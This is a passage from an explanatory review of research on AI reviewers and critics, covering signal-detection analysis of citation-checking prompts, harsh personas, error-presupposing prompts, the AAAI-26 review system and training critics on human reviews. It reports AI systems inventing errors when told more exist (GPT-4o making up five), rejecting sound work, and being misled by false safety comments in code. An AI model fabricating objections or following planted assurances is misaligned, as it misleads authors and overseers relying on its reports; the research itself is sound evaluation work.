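The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. If a reviewer lowers its threshold and nothing else changes, both $z$ values rise by the same amount and d′ stays where it was. For GPT-5.4, the original prompt gives

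$$z(0.485) - z(0.156) = -0.04 - (-1.01) = 0.97$$

and the stricter one gives

$$z(0.663) - z(0.226) = 0.42 - (-0.75) = 1.17$$

The table below applies the formula to Verma's results for wrong pages in court opinions. The last column shows what the precision would be if, for illustration, 5% of the citations a lawyer checked had the wrong page.

| Model | Prompt | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Precision |
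|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 48.5% | 15.6% | 0.97 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | Stricter | 66.3% | 22.6% | 1.17 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Original | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.37 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Stricter | 73.2% | 19.5% | 1.48 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.39 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stricter | 51.5% | 5.1% | 1.67 | 35% |
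| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original | 59.2% | 11.9% | 1.41 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stricter | 77.9% | 36.4% | 1.12 | 10% |

Verma's conclusion is right about Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose d′ fell, but it looks too strong for GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 had only lowered its threshold until it caught 66.3% of the wrong pages, its false-alarm rate would have risen to about 29%, but it rose to only 22.6%. By the same calculation, d′ rose in 12 of the 14 configurations for the opinions and 11 of the 14 for the briefs, and two of the five falls were smaller than 0.01. The median gain was about 0.14 for the opinions and 0.29 for the briefs.

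Still, Verma is right that the models became more skeptical. Signal detection theory measures this with the criterion, which is minus half the sum of the two $z$ values and falls when a reviewer needs less doubt to object. GPT-5.4's criterion fell from 0.52 to 0.17, a larger change than its 0.20 gain in d′. So the prompt mostly lowered the threshold for objecting and improved discrimination a little.

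On the court opinions, extended reasoning with the original prompt raised GPT-5.4's d′ from 0.97 to 1.37, twice the gain from the stricter prompt, and slightly lowered the false-alarm rate. On the briefs, the two gains were about equal. For a model like this one, turning on extended reasoning may be a better first step than making the prompt stricter.

A higher d′ doesn't guarantee that each objection is more trustworthy. GPT-5.4's precision fell slightly, from 14% to 13%, even though its d′ rose. In 1,000 citations, 50 with the wrong page, the stricter prompt would catch about 9 more errors and flag about 67 more sound citations. Precision depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which fell from 3.1 to 2.9. For Claude Opus 4.6, both the ratio and precision rose.

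In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers found a larger share of the errors than any other reviewer in the study. Accuracy did not improve significantly, however, because the model also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair. A reviewer from a different model family found fewer errors but made 2.3 rejections per useful repair and improved accuracy.

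### How far to trust the calculation

The formula for d′ assumes that doubt follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread in each. If the spreads differ, a change of threshold alone can alter d′. For this to explain GPT-5.4's whole improvement, doubt would have to vary about 1.8 times as much among the sound citations as among the wrong pages. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure is 3.7 times, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash doubt would have to vary less among the sound citations. Such large and inconsistent differences seem unlikely, but yes-or-no answers under two prompts can't rule them out. If the models also reported how confident they were, researchers could check this by applying many thresholds to the same answers.

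More seriously, the two rates seem to cover different kinds of citation. Every hard error is in a citation with a page number, because Verma created these errors by changing the page number. The false-alarm rate appears to cover all the sound citations, and 64% of the case citations in the opinions gave no page. The stricter prompt is mostly about pages and quotations, so its false-alarm rate may have been higher for sound citations with page numbers than the overall rate suggests. If so, the table makes the prompt look better than it was. Separate false-alarm rates for citations with and without page numbers would show whether this happened.

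The briefs contained at most 145 case citations with page numbers, a small sample, so the smaller changes in d′ there may be due to chance.

Verma also tried even smaller sets, of 17 to 37 citations each, built around cases that criticize other cases or explain why those cases don't apply. On these sets, the stricter prompt sometimes reduced false alarms. In one set, GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate fell from 14.8% to zero, while its detection rate on the matching faulty citations rose from 73.5% to 82.9%. With so few citations this is only a hint, but a prompt that makes a model read more closely would ideally have this effect.

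### Telling a reviewer to be harsh

Verma's prompt doesn't mention attitude. Prompts that do are common, but few researchers have tested them on both sound and faulty work.

Li and colleagues reviewed conference papers with a strict prompt that comes fairly close to a request for harshness. They required concrete evidence for a high rating and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it affected the scientific assessment. The prompt lowered the scores of 95% of the papers but left the papers in much the same order, so it can't have done much to help the reviewer tell better papers from worse ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order, and for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 it was about 0.94.

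The strict prompt also didn't make the reviewers' scores less sensitive to presentation. Li and colleagues had other models rewrite the papers to emphasize favorable results already in them. This raised scores by an average of 0.20 points under the standard prompt and 0.38 under the strict one, despite the instruction about presentation. Other kinds of rewriting showed no consistent difference between the prompts.

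A lower threshold can still be useful if the reviewer was too lenient. Li and colleagues chose equal numbers of papers from six bands of human scores between 1 and 8.5, so the average human score was probably around 5. The AI reviewers averaged 6.30 under the standard prompt and a much closer 4.93 under the strict one. An editor who uses a fixed cutoff might therefore make better decisions with the strict prompt, even though the reviewer is no better at ranking papers.

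Dong and colleagues found something similar in a different task, where models had to decide whether to act, for example by calling a tool. They made models more likely to act through steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. This changed the models' threshold for acting without significantly changing how well they recognized when action was appropriate. Accuracy rose in models that had acted too rarely and fell in models that had acted too often. By analogy, asking for harshness might help a flattering reviewer and harm one that already objects too much.

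Some developers go further and give the model a persona to play. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) defines six. The Critic applies strict standards, emphasizes flaws and often gives skeptical verdicts by default. The Optimist gives good ratings most of the time. Both descriptions determine the likely verdict before the model reads anything, which amounts to setting a threshold.

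In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) used personas to generate bad reviews as training examples for a system that recognizes deficient AI reviews. Three of the nine personas were competent, and the other six each had a characteristic fault, such as being hostile and belittling or applying double standards. Experts then judged 1,800 of the resulting reviews, because a model doesn't always follow its assigned persona. The study doesn't measure whether the hostile persona found more real errors than the competent ones. Even so, people who want a tough reviewer should be wary of telling a model to be hostile, since these researchers used that persona to produce bad reviews.

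Only one test of a devil's advocate covered here included true statements, and it was very small and used steering instead of a prompt. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered a model towards that persona and gave it eight true claims and eight false ones. The model answered correctly on seven of the true claims and six of the false ones, and its other three answers were unclear, so it did not simply contradict everything. But the claims were simple facts, such as whether water is an element, and a model that gets those right may still object to a sound experiment.

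Telling a model to distrust something may also work less well than hiding it from the model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes research on code that had comments with false assurances of safety. Separating the code from the comments protected AI reviewers better than telling them not to believe the comments. A reviewer of scientific papers faces a similar problem with confident abstracts, but hiding the abstract would also hide some of what the reviewer needs to check.

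### Telling a reviewer that there are errors

A prompt such as "find the mistakes in this draft" presupposes that there are mistakes. Some researchers do this deliberately. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes a debate between models in which each critic is told to point out any inaccuracies in another model's answer, not asked whether it agrees. The paper acknowledges that this biases the critics towards finding faults, "true or otherwise," and presents the bias as a remedy for models that agree with each other too easily. This may work in a debate, where others can reject a bad objection, but an author working alone with a reviewer has to identify the bad objections without help.

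Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested whether models report more errors when a proofreading prompt presupposes them. Six models read 123 short passages from student essays, each passage with three to seven language errors. Only two reported significantly more errors when told "This text has errors—find them" than when asked "Does this text have errors?", and the increase was about 0.6 errors per passage.

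Telling the models how many errors a passage contained had a much larger effect. Yang gave them a number either two above or two below the true count. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one, out of a possible difference of four. The two Gemini models' counts hardly changed, but these models also missed many errors whatever the prompt.

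The extra errors reported weren't necessarily real. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first found only one, the misspelling "theirselves." When told there were six, it repeated that correction and made up five more errors, including four misplaced spaces.

Even giving the proofreader the true number of errors improved its corrections only slightly. In a follow-up test on 83 of the passages, its average score for reporting the right number of errors rose by 0.22, but its average score for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who judged the proofreader by counting its objections would have overestimated how much it had improved.

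Every passage in Yang contained an error, so the assumption that there were mistakes was always true. The test can't show what happens when a writer submits an error-free draft and asks for its mistakes, which is the case that matters most for false alarms.

Other evidence suggests that models react too strongly to being told how common something is. In Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, open models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. When the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written, most models trained as assistants shifted their answers by more than the figure justified. Base models, which lack that training, shifted less. If the same is true of reviewing, telling a reviewer that most drafts contain serious errors will make it too suspicious, even if that is true.

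Prompting a model to suspect a particular item may work the same way. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models code with cues, such as a note that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable. The cues mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, and had less effect on how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code.

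In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) included proper controls. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one sound problem and one made impossible by a single changed detail, such as a load heavier than the beam could bear. The original prompt didn't warn that a problem might be impossible, and it required each answer to end with "solved" or "cannot solve."

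Three recent Claude models together failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they were given. In 11 of those cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported "solved." A better way to report the flaw would have helped these models more than added suspicion.

Yang and Wang then retested four models from one provider with a prompt that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones. So even a fairly neutral invitation to report a flaw hurt performance on sound problems, an effect Yang and Wang could detect only because they had paired each impossible problem with a sound one.

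Some newer models didn't need to be asked for skepticism: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems under the original prompt. Nearly all the models rarely rejected sound problems, but gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model, rejected 14 of them and only 10 of the impossible ones. Each time, the reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so even its correct rejections didn't come from detecting a flaw. These problems have exact answers that a capable model can compute, so the newer models' success may not carry over to vaguer judgments about a paper or a brief.

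### Telling a reviewer what to check

Instructions about what to check can help the model learn something new about the work, whereas an instruction to be harsh leaves it with the same evidence. Verma's results are consistent with this, since most of the models discriminated better with the list of checks. But the list also lowered their thresholds, even though it included no instruction to be suspicious.

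The rule about quotations, which required the model to reject a citation if the quoted words weren't in the text it was given, may be partly responsible. Lawyers often alter quotations with brackets and ellipses, and a quotation can run over onto the next page, so a model that applied the rule literally would reject some sound citations. A looser rule might keep much of the gain in detection, which didn't depend on quotations alone. GPT-5's detection rate rose by 14.1 points for hard errors with a verbatim quotation and by 10.5 points for those without one.

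Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tried a shorter instruction on scientific papers. Two older open models reviewed 55 papers containing 145 planted errors. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results, and the claims about figures with the figures themselves.

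The added instruction improved detection, but the gain is hard to interpret. The instruction pointed to places where Alharbi had planted many of the errors, and a reviewer of an ordinary paper would have no such guidance. Alharbi also used the instruction only on papers with planted errors and gave the unaltered papers the ordinary prompt, so we can't tell from the study whether the instruction also increased false alarms.

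General reviewing criteria are less specific than a list of checks, but they can still change how a model scores papers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026), a model without any guidelines gave most papers a score close to the average, but it used much more of the scale when given the official guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A reviewer has to vary its scores to distinguish good papers from bad ones, though varied scores can still be wrong.

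A prompt can change what a reviewer does as well as what it looks for. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), changing the prompt raised the share of planted errors that Claude Code found by more than 30 percentage points and led it to use its tools much more.

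## Making the reviewer check its objections first

A reviewer can also test an objection before the author sees it. In the supplement example, the reviewer could have dropped its objection to the percentage after one line of arithmetic. Asking the model "Are you sure the percentage is wrong?" is a weaker check, because the model can only reread the text it has already misjudged. Many reviewing systems combine both kinds of check, so it is hard to tell which kind improves the reviews.

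### The AAAI-26 system

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, gave every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting one AI review alongside the human ones. There were 22,977 such papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which ran on GPT-5, finished the whole job in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. It handled each paper in five steps:

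1. Software converts the PDF into text in which equations and tables keep their structure. In early tests, the model had misread both when it had only the PDF.
2. The model makes five passes over the paper, each with its own instructions. They cover the story (whether the evidence supports the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations (such as baselines and statistics), correctness (equations, proofs and algorithms) and significance (how the work compares with earlier work).
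3. The model combines its findings into a draft review.
4. In a self-critique, the model rereads the draft against the paper and lists unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations.
5. The model revises the draft to deal with that list.

With separate passes, the model doesn't have to look for everything at once. It can run Python code in the passes on evaluations and correctness, for instance to test an equation, and it can search the web for related published work in the pass on significance. These tools can give the model new facts, whereas the self-critique only has it reread the paper.

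Biswas and colleagues found only one mistake among the 1,356 references in a sample of 100 reviews, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. They also had a smaller model screen every review for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected whatever it flagged. But this model had no access to the papers, so it couldn't check whether an objection was right.

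### What SPECS measures

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues built SPECS, a set of papers with planted errors, named after the initials of the five passes. They had GPT-5.4 insert 783 errors into the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one error per copy. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each review had identified the planted error. The full system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for the reviewer with a single prompt.

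The improvement was largest for errors in a paper's story, where detection rose from 35% with the single prompt to 67%. Detection of correctness errors rose from 61% to 76%.

The later steps also lost some good objections. The pass on significance found 82 of the 154 significance errors, but the finished reviews mentioned only 69. The model may have left the others out to keep the draft manageable, or withdrawn them after the self-critique. The system was not tested without the self-critique, so that step's effect is unknown.

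A bigger gap is that SPECS, as reported, measures detection but not false alarms. Biswas and colleagues didn't run the system on unaltered papers and count its wrong objections. Eight rounds of work will probably produce more objections than one, so some of the 21-point gain could come simply from raising more objections. Respondents to the conference's survey thought the AI reviews somewhat more likely than human ones to contain technical errors, which gives some reason for concern about accuracy.

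SPECS may also reward nitpicking. Two people independently inspected 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to raise and nine were too minor to mention. They disagreed on the other four. A review still gets full credit for pointing out any of the nine minor ones.

### Twelve reviewers and clean copies

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a study from November 2026 by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, includes the clean copies that SPECS lacks. The researchers chose 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine-learning papers, and made three faulty copies of each. Each copy had up to four errors, one of each type:

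- General issues, such as an abstract that contradicts the results
- Mathematics, such as a product where there should be a sum
- Numerics, such as an abstract that mentions 140 galaxies when the table lists 14
- Citations, such as a claim that reverses what the cited paper found

The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Three models from different companies judged whether each review had found each error. One researcher checked these judgments for a single paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five cases, the models had given the reviews too much credit.

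Six of the twelve reviewers were single calls to a model, using three models, each run with a short prompt and with a long one. Two were Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, run with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available reviewers. The last was Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves and froze the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they couldn't have adjusted it to suit those papers.

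Skepthical has four modules. The one for general issues combines reports from models made by three companies. The other three use outside checks:

- The citations module picks up to ten important claims about other papers, then a few more that look suspicious. It downloads the cited papers, and a model compares each claim with the paper itself, under instructions to ignore anything else it knows.
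- The numerics module has two models list the numbers worth checking. It keeps only those that both models found and backed with the same quotation. A third model then reads the number from the quotation without being told what the others read, and ordinary code does the arithmetic.
- The mathematics module extracts important equations, has a second model check that it copied them correctly, and tests them with algebra software. Another program checks the units.

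The table gives the results for all of these except the public reviewers. It also includes a medium-length prompt that Zubeldia and colleagues tested separately. The short prompt is one sentence asking for a referee report. The medium one (471 words) names the four types of error and gives brief examples. The long one (5,946 words) also uses Skepthical's instructions to explain in detail how to look for these errors.

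| Reviewer | Prompt | Detection rate, astrophysics | Detection rate, machine learning | Wrong flags, astrophysics | Wrong flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Medium | 52.5% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
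| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 20.9% | 48.9% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | Short | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code | Medium | 53.1% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code | Long | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

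The choice of model made the biggest difference. With the short prompt, the share of errors GPT-5.5 found was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields, mainly because GPT-5.5 was much better at mathematics and numerics. The public reviewers did worse than the best single calls. Stanford's Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, and two small open models, including one trained on conference reviews, found less than 3% in either field.

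The long prompt helped the weaker models most. Gemini's detection rate rose by 25 points on astrophysics and 40 on machine learning. GPT-5.5 gained 17 points on machine learning but almost nothing on astrophysics.

Most of the gain in detection came from naming the types of error, since the medium prompt captured much of it. On astrophysics, however, 17 to 27% of the objections were wrong with the medium prompt, compared with 3 to 6% with the long one. So the long prompt's extra 5,500 words seem to have been most useful for keeping out wrong objections. On machine learning, though, single calls with the two prompts produced similar shares of wrong objections.

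Tools made little difference if the model didn't use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code found fewer errors than a single call to the same model. Although it could run code, it wrote no scripts on the astrophysics papers. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 longer scripts and beat the single call on astrophysics by 12 points for numerics and 16 for mathematics.

### When reading the source is compulsory

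The strongest evidence for a compulsory check comes from the astrophysics citations. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors, and none of the other eleven systems found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers, but according to the records it never did.

On machine-learning papers, this advantage disappeared. Skepthical found 53.3% of the citation errors, but two of the single calls reached 57.8% without access to any cited paper, and Claude Code reached 60.0%.

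Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons. First, more of the machine-learning citation errors were easy to spot for someone who knows the field, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics). Second, the models seem to know the machine-learning literature better, since they also caught more of the errors that required reading the source.

The second reason appears to matter more. With the long prompt, the three single models together found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. If the mix of easy and hard errors had been the same in both fields, the machine-learning figure would still have been 39.6%, so the mix explains only about a quarter of the difference. This is a rough estimate because Claude sorted the errors into easy and hard in a single pass.

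A third possibility is that different models planted the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro in machine learning, and that Gemini's were easier to spot. If so, Skepthical should have improved a lot too, but it improved by less than 7 points.

If the researchers are right, looking up a source helps when the model doesn't already know what the source contains. Lookups are therefore probably more useful for a paper in an obscure subfield, a new result or an unpublished court filing than for a famous paper.

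Skepthical can still check only the claims it selects. Its citation check found 11 of the 21 citation errors identified in its astrophysics reviews, and the errors it missed were mostly in claims it had not selected. The numerics check found 27 of 36 numerical errors. The mathematics check found only 7 of 31 mathematical errors, so a model found most of them by reading the papers, without help from the algebra software.

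### How many of the objections were wrong

The table's last two columns show the share of a system's objections to the clean copies that the judges found clearly wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues call these figures "false-positive rates," but they aren't false-alarm rates in the sense used here. The false-alarm rates are unknown because nobody counted the sound passages that the systems could have flagged.

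The number of wrong objections and their share of all objections can support opposite conclusions. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections with the short prompt, of which 12 (9.2%) were wrong. With the long prompt, it raised 69, of which 9 (13.0%) were wrong. The share rose because the long prompt roughly halved the number of general objections, which are rarely wrong. Authors would still have had fewer false alarms to deal with, and the system also found 17 percentage points more of the planted errors with the long prompt.

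Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges found 30% of them wrong on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. Mathematical objections made up half of all the wrong objections in both fields.

The study gives no explicit reason, but several are plausible. Models sometimes misread equations, as the AAAI team found, and a single misread sign can make a model object to a correct formula. Errors are also probably rare in a finished paper's equations, which lowers precision.

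The way the objections were judged may also have contributed. A panel of models judged the general objections, and it is easy to find some merit in a complaint about clarity or scope, whereas an objection to an equation is usually either right or wrong. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections and may have rejected some valid ones.

This choice of judge also makes Skepthical's low share of wrong objections less convincing. An objection that had passed its mathematics module would probably pass again when the same module served as judge. No person checked the verdicts on wrong objections, and the models on the panel for general issues agreed with each other only moderately.

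Skepthical's advantage in detection also depends on which prompt GPT-5.5 was given. Skepthical found significantly more astrophysics errors than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt, but did not differ significantly from GPT-5.5 with the medium prompt in either field. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while single calls with the short or long prompt cost about 50 cents and took a minute or two. The best argument for paying more is that far fewer of Skepthical's objections were wrong, but that result most needs an independent judge.

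### Trying to knock an objection down

Another way to check an objection is to have models try to disprove it, and to keep it only if they fail. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used this approach during a month-long search for defects, mainly in security software. Some models proposed defects, and others were told to disprove them. Some of the challengers saw the full argument for a defect, while others saw only the claim, so that a persuasive argument couldn't mislead all of them. A model from a different company gave another opinion, and the remaining claims had to pass a practical test.

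The process eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Four of the remaining candidates received official vulnerability identifiers, so the process kept some real defects.

Agarwal added the compulsory test after more than 80 agents wrongly agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, contained a certain flaw. Ten of them had been assigned to review the claim. The flaw could exist only if the software responded differently in two situations, but when a new agent ran it, the responses were identical. The earlier agents had all made the same wrong assumption about how the software worked, so their agreement was little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion.

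Unanimous rejection can be wrong too. In another project, the agents dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require an impractically large file. A person overruled them, and an agent with a different assignment found that a tiny file could trigger it.

The 79% figure doesn't show how well the process separates real defects from imaginary ones. Agarwal didn't measure how many of the rejected candidates were real, and a process that rejected candidates at random could reach the same figure. Agarwal also didn't test the process with individual stages removed. The model from a different company accounted for only about five rejections, while the practical test settled a question that 80 agents had gotten wrong.

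*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) applies refutation to scientific papers without an outside check. Five skeptics each look for a different kind of limitation that the authors haven't mentioned. An advocate defends the paper, and each skeptic must then revise or withdraw its objection. Finally, a single model call reviews each remaining objection from all five points of view.

This last step raised precision, the share of objections that match one made by human reviewers or later papers, from 34.6% to 40.3%. But it rejected only 2 of 908 objections and merged 171 with others, so much of the gain probably comes from having fewer duplicates. The developers take the low rejection rate as a sign that the earlier debate had already removed the bad objections. It could equally mean that the model tends not to reject objections, even bad ones.

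The advocate may not have argued very hard either. In all three debates printed in the main text, its reply opens with "We acknowledge" or "We agree." A model that tends to agree with its user may also agree with a skeptic, even when its job is to argue back.

Better evidence comes from *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their system, EquiReview-R, starts with the objections of an existing AI reviewer. For each objection, it must find the strongest evidence for and against it in the paper under review and state what would settle the matter. It then keeps, narrows or removes the objection. Only after this does it look for problems the review missed.

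The researchers compared this with a control that made about the same number of model calls but used them to look for more problems. They tested both on 271 new papers and counted how many reviews contained a major objection that should have been removed or narrowed:

| System | Objections per paper | Reviews with an unjustified major objection |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 17.6 | 15.5% |
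| Same reviewer with extra searching | 21.9 | 17.3% |
| EquiReview-R | 12.9 | 8.1% |

Extra work helped only when it went into checking. In a separate test on matched pairs of sound and faulty items, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the planted problems and raised false alarms on 3.3% of the sound items. The control found 96.7% but raised false alarms on 10.8%. By the formula in the previous section, d′ is about 3.6 for EquiReview-R and 3.1 for the control, so the checks made the system better at distinguishing sound items from faulty ones, not just more reluctant to object.

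However, all the judges were versions of GPT-5.6, and they often disagreed about which objections were major. The test would be more convincing with human experts as judges.

### Information or another opinion

EquiReview-R had no outside source, but its checks had the model return to the paper with a specific question, and the answer may have been in a passage it had overlooked. A general request to reconsider gives the model less direction and may just lead to more objections.

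Having the same model repeat its review seems to add little. Song (2026) tested this on software, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes earlier work in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a second review in the same conversation scored 21.7% on F1, which combines precision and detection, while a review in a fresh conversation scored 28.6%. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh review. A fresh conversation may therefore help mainly by avoiding the harm of a second round.

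A second review can catch more errors when a different model does it. Song found that two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another caught 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

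In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and running the same model again found no more. All the systems together found 93.

Pooling reviews also combines their false alarms. The eleven systems that Litvak lists wrote 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and some probably identified real errors that Litvak hadn't planted, but nobody checked how many were right. Checking objections can't catch errors that no reviewer raises. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

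Keeping only the objections on which several models agree can leave in wrong ones, because models often make the same mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Agreement is still some evidence that an objection is right, but much weaker evidence than it would be if the models made their mistakes independently.

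Doing arithmetic, reading a cited source or running a program adds information because the result depends on something other than the model's opinion. Even a quotation can add information in this way. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a model checks criticisms from conference reviews. To reject a criticism as refuted, the model has to copy out a passage of eight or more words from the reviewed paper that answers it. A program then confirms that the passage really appears in the paper.

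A quotation from the paper works well against an objection such as "You never explain how you chose the sample," but it can't show that a proof is valid. Relying on quotations can also be unfair to the reviewer, because the model checks the final version of the paper, and the authors may have added the quoted passage in response to the criticism.

Checking the facts doesn't settle every objection. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 232 reviews in which a model rejected a proposed software fix. In 216 of them, the model supported its objection with a concrete example or the result of a command it had run. Some of the rejections were still false alarms. In most of these, the model objected to behavior that the official fix also has. It was wrong about what the software should do, and evidence of what the software did could not settle that.

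A developer can judge a proposed check by considering whether its result would change if the objection were wrong. Recalculating the percentage in the supplement study with a calculator passes this test. The 80 agents failed it because they endorsed a flaw that didn't exist. Searching the full paper can settle whether the study lacked a comparison group, as the other objection claimed. If it did, someone still has to decide how much that weakens the conclusion, and a second opinion may be the best check available for that decision.

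## Training a model to criticize

Training can change a model's abilities and habits, while prompts and checks work with the abilities it already has. Developers have trained critics to imitate human reviewers, find planted errors, make groups of people stop and think, and agree less with users. Many of these methods reward something easier to measure than whether an objection is true, such as a human-like rating or a critical tone.

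### Imitating human reviewers

A simple way to train a critic is to have it reproduce human reviews. Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, did this with a small open Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They collected 141,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, then kept about 79,000 whose reviewers said they were confident. They paired each review with the earliest version of the paper they could get, because authors often fix the problems in later versions. They then trained the model to predict each review word by word from the paper.

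This training removed the model's leniency. On 400 newer papers, OpenReviewer gave an average rating of 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human reviewers. The Llama model had given 8.1 before the training, and GPT-4o gave 7.7. OpenReviewer's ratings were 0.96 points away from the average human rating for the same paper, compared with 2.34 points for GPT-4o.

However, a program that gave every paper a 5.4 would have done about as well. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, and if they roughly follow a bell curve, their average distance from the mean is about 0.96. So these figures show that OpenReviewer was about as strict as human reviewers, but not that it could tell good papers from bad ones.

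OpenReviewer found under 2% of the errors in the later planted-error test in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. OpenReviewer and the other small open model in the test also had the highest shares of wrong objections on clean papers. OpenReviewer saw only the first 15 pages of each paper, but that limit can't explain much of its poor result, since half of the machine-learning papers had nine pages or fewer.

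The model may have done poorly because it is small. The other small open model, which has 14 billion parameters, did little better, even though it is part of a system for detecting errors in papers.

Training on human reviews may also be to blame. Human reviewers seldom mention a wrong digit in an abstract, so their reviews give a model little practice at finding one. This kind of training also rewards likely sentences, such as "The experiments are limited," which is likely to appear in a review of almost any paper. It may even teach the model to make unfounded objections. Idahl and Ahmadi removed the papers' appendices, so a review that criticized a proof in an appendix would have taught the model to criticize a proof it couldn't see.

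Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on both explanations in *IntelliAsk*. They trained models to ask authors critical questions, and an automatic scorer rated the questions from 0 to 3. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.02 at first and 0.03 after imitating human reviewers' questions. Reinforcement learning raised the same model's score to 0.17. OpenReviewer scored 0.10. A newer 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.28 without any of this training.

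Imitation therefore added almost nothing when the model stayed the same, which is evidence against using it as the training target. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, also describes imitation as mainly teaching style and structure. But the larger model did better without training than the small one did after its best training, so the starting model matters too. Other features of the model matter besides size, since human raters gave an older model with 32 billion parameters a score of only 0.05.

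OpenReviewer's failure probably has both causes. A more direct test would be to give the planted errors to the original Llama model and to a leading model trained on the same 79,000 reviews.

### Rewarding a model for finding known errors

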